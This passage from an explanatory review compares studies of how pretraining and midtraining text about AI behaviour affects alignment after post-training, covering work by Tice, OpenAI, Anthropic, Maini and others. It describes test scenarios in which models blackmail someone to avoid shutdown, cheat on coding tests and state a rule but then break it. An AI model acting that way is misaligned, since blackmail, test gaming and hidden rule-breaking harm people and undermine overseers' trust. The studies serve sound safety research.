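After post-training, the model that had read extra stories about badly behaved AI chose misaligned actions less often than the one that had read ordinary text. This also goes against the idea that training text simply outweighs later training. The researchers suggest that seeing more bad behavior early may make that behavior easier for later training to target.

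### OpenAI's attempt to extend the result

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes an experiment with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one version on 230,000 of Tice's documents about well-behaved AI (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number about badly behaved AI. A third version skipped this stage.

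Each version then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning problems, with automatically checked rewards. This training used no human feedback, and OpenAI deliberately left out safety training because it could have strengthened or hidden the documents' effect. The experiment therefore tests whether that effect survives reasoning training, but not whether it survives human feedback.

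On Tice's questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order. But the differences between them were smaller than those between Tice's models, and all three chose the aligned action much more often than Tice's models did.

On most of the seven chat tests, it made little difference whether the AI in the documents behaved well or badly. These tests included deception in situations taken from real ChatGPT conversations and compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models. The version trained on documents about well-behaved AI did better on a blackmail scenario, but the version trained on documents about badly behaved AI did better on a test of concern for human well-being. On every chat test, both did at least as well as the version trained without the documents.

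The last set of tests had the models act as agents. Some of these tests used coding problems that the models could pass only by cheating. The three versions' average results across the set did not differ significantly.

OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may have made alignment failures more noticeable to the model, which then learned good conduct more efficiently during reinforcement learning. That would explain why stories about bad AI sometimes helped. But each version was trained only once, so some of the odd results could be due to chance.

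### Why the two studies differ

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | About the size of o4-mini |
| When the model read the documents | Throughout pretraining, or only near the end | After pretraining |
| Amount of added text | 5.5 billion tokens, or 500 million near the end | 340 million tokens |
| Later training | SFT and DPO, with some safety examples | SFT and reinforcement learning, without safety examples |
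| Tests | Two-choice questions | The same questions, plus chat and agent tests |

The type of test probably explains most of the disagreement. Both teams found an effect on the two-choice questions. Only OpenAI ran the chat and agent tests, where the effect mostly disappeared. Tice's models might have shown the same pattern, but they were too weak for realistic agent tests.

Timing alone is a weaker explanation. When Tice and colleagues added 500 million tokens of documents about well-behaved AI only at the very end of base training, the post-trained model chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents appeared throughout. Those 500 million tokens aren't much more text than OpenAI used. But OpenAI's model had probably been trained on far more ordinary text beforehand, so OpenAI's documents would have made up a much smaller share of its training.

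Model size and later training may also have mattered. OpenAI's versions gave mostly aligned answers whatever documents they were trained on, which left less room for improvement. Training in reasoning may have weakened the documents' effect. On all but one of the chat tests, the models' behavior improved during reinforcement learning, although the rewards were unrelated to alignment.

### Documents that explain the reasons

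Anthropic had more success with realistic tests. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the main tests put a model in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI that handles a company's email learns that a man is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. The team trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about AI systems that act admirably. After the same general SFT, the blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents. Few of the stories resembled the tests, and many described ordinary difficult conversations.

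The benefit of Anthropic's constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning. But this training, unlike OpenAI's, used tasks designed to teach harmlessness, so it may have reinforced what the documents taught. The documents also differed in content, since Anthropic's described Claude itself and the reasons for its values, while OpenAI's described various AI systems in particular situations. The two results also conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI's documents about well-behaved AI did have a clear advantage on the blackmail test, though on only that one of the chat tests.

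Kutasov and colleagues attribute Claude 4's blackmail to a gap in its feedback training. Nearly all of its safety training consisted of chats, and they think that when the model had to act as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned about AI from text. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This supports the view that a model can still draw on norms it learned from text in situations its feedback training didn't cover.

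Yet better post-training closed the gap at least as well as the documents did. The team first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do wrong in dilemmas like those in the tests, which reduced misaligned behavior only from 22% to 15%. Choosing the examples with the reward model from Anthropic's RLHF worked even less well, apparently because that model was unreliable in such situations. Training on examples in which the AI explained its ethical reasoning reduced the rate to about 3%.

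The most efficient data were conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. Only three million tokens of these reduced the rate to about 1%. The conversations were demonstrations, but the researchers say that reinforcement learning on the same kinds of prompts, with suitable rewards, had similar effects. These results come from a different mix of tests than the 65% and 19%, so they don't show which method is stronger, but they do show that the failure of the earlier feedback didn't mean later training couldn't change the norm.

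### Rewriting harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) changed what models read about harm in general. They rewrote dangerous or hateful passages to add context. For example, they turned the caption of a postcard showing a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the racism behind such killings to a child. They turned the most harmful text into dialogues in which someone refuses a request, and then into moral lessons.

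They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of this material, then gave them all SFT that included refusals. After that, nearly every harmful request failed, whichever combination the model was pretrained on. The researchers then trained the models on school mathematics and tried the harmful requests again.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded after math training |
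|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten passages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

The team also inserted a special tag throughout harmful passages. When the model generates text, a search method can drop any draft that the model seems likely to follow with the tag. This lowered the success rate to about 8%. When training did not include the tag until SFT, the rate was about 30%.

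Maini and colleagues conclude that "alignment is not unlearning", and their results resemble the test with tax forms. Models that looked alike after safety training differed after further training on something unrelated. But the safety training was a modest amount of SFT, with no preference training, while the rewritten text alone came to about 100 billion tokens. The refusals in the pretraining text were also much like ordinary safety demonstrations, except that there were more of them and they came earlier in training. The experiment shows that a norm lasts longer when a model is trained on many more examples of it, but not that text is more effective than the same amount of feedback.

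Removing harmful text made these models less safe, whereas removing text about AI made Tice's models choose the better option more often. One possible reason is that a model has to recognize a harmful request before it can refuse it, while Tice's questions stated both options. A model trained without any text about bombs may fail to recognize that a request to build one is harmful.

### How early the text has to come

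Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) followed up in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* by introducing the same kinds of material at the start of pretraining or after 20% or 60% of it. With ordinary text generation, models that began with only safe text and got the new material later were often the safest. With the search method that uses tags, introducing the material at the start worked best.

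Starting early may matter more for moral values. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted short first-person reflections into about 10% of the documents used to train a 3-billion-parameter model. Each reflection commented on the preceding text in light of a written constitution. One version of the model was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, and another was trained on the same reflections only in the final stage. All versions then received the same SFT and no preference training.

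The version with reflections throughout training followed the constitution more closely and chose risky actions less often in moral dilemmas unlike anything in its training. It ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the version with late reflections and the models with no reflections put learning and creativity first. Starting early gave an advantage on the dilemmas of about four percentage points for a smaller model trained on 100 billion tokens and 19 points for the larger one trained on 500 billion. However, late reflections worked at least as well against attempts to trick the models into helping with harmful requests.

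The benefits also depended on post-training. The SFT answers came from the same generator as the reflections and expressed the same values, and the benefits shrank when Minder and colleagues used ordinary answers instead. The text gave the model a character to draw on, but later training had to connect the assistant to that character.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found that training text can have an effect that appears only after preference training. They took six copies of a partly trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo model and trained each on a different final 500 million tokens, such as ordinary web pages, mathematics, discussions of how AI should behave, or harmful requests with critiques of unsafe answers. After identical SFT, the copies refused harmful requests about equally often. DPO on UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from GPT-4, then reduced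 refusals by 32 percentage points in the copy that had finished on web pages and by 24 in the copy that had finished on the safety critiques. Reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task produced a similar difference between copies.

The discussions of how AI should behave gave little or no protection, though they stated the relevant norms at length. Concrete examples of unsafe answers, with critiques of what was wrong with them, worked better, but the critiques protected refusals only when they came last. When Lu and colleagues added the same amount of text to a model already trained on about four trillion tokens, the effect nearly disappeared. This makes it more plausible that OpenAI's documents were too small a share of its model's training text.

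### How easily later training overrides the text

Training documents can also determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical fine-tuning can end up with different values if they were first trained on different descriptions of their intended behavior.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested whether the documents a model reads still affect its choices after further training, using models with up to 110 billion parameters. In their fictional setting, an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading ships. Some models read documents about dispatchers that follow a charter giving priority to crews that have had less work, while others read about dispatchers that choose the cheapest crew. The researchers then trained all the models on 8,192 examples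 in which both principles led to the same choice. When the principles later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had read about the charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had read about dispatchers that did so.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favored profit over the charter. The model trained on 190 million tokens about the charter now followed it only 13% of the time. It could still describe the charter, and its stated preference was still to follow rules rather than make a profit.

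This is less surprising than it sounds, because the other 8,028 examples didn't favor either principle, and the 164 that did all favored the same one. It is still strong evidence that a small amount of later training can displace a norm learned from a large amount of text. The charter was invented, though, and nothing else in the model's pretraining supported it. A norm found in millions of ordinary stories could be harder to displace.

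Documents were more useful where later training gave no guidance. In another experiment, the examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. The largest model followed the other two 53% of the time when trained on documents about the charter and 19% of the time when not. The benefit was smaller when the documents described those two rules without showing an AI applying them.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly fragile results from using documents to teach models that bad behavior belongs only in a specially marked setting. This reduced misalignment in a 120-billion-parameter model but did not reliably do so in smaller and larger ones, and asking for the bad behavior in the training prompts worked better.

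The effect also depends on the kind of later training. In a Gemma model with 26 billion parameters, training on text about the charter raised how often the model followed it by 34 percentage points after SFT on the ambiguous examples, but by only eight after reinforcement learning on the same task with automatic rewards. When allowed to reason in writing, the model often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest one anyway.
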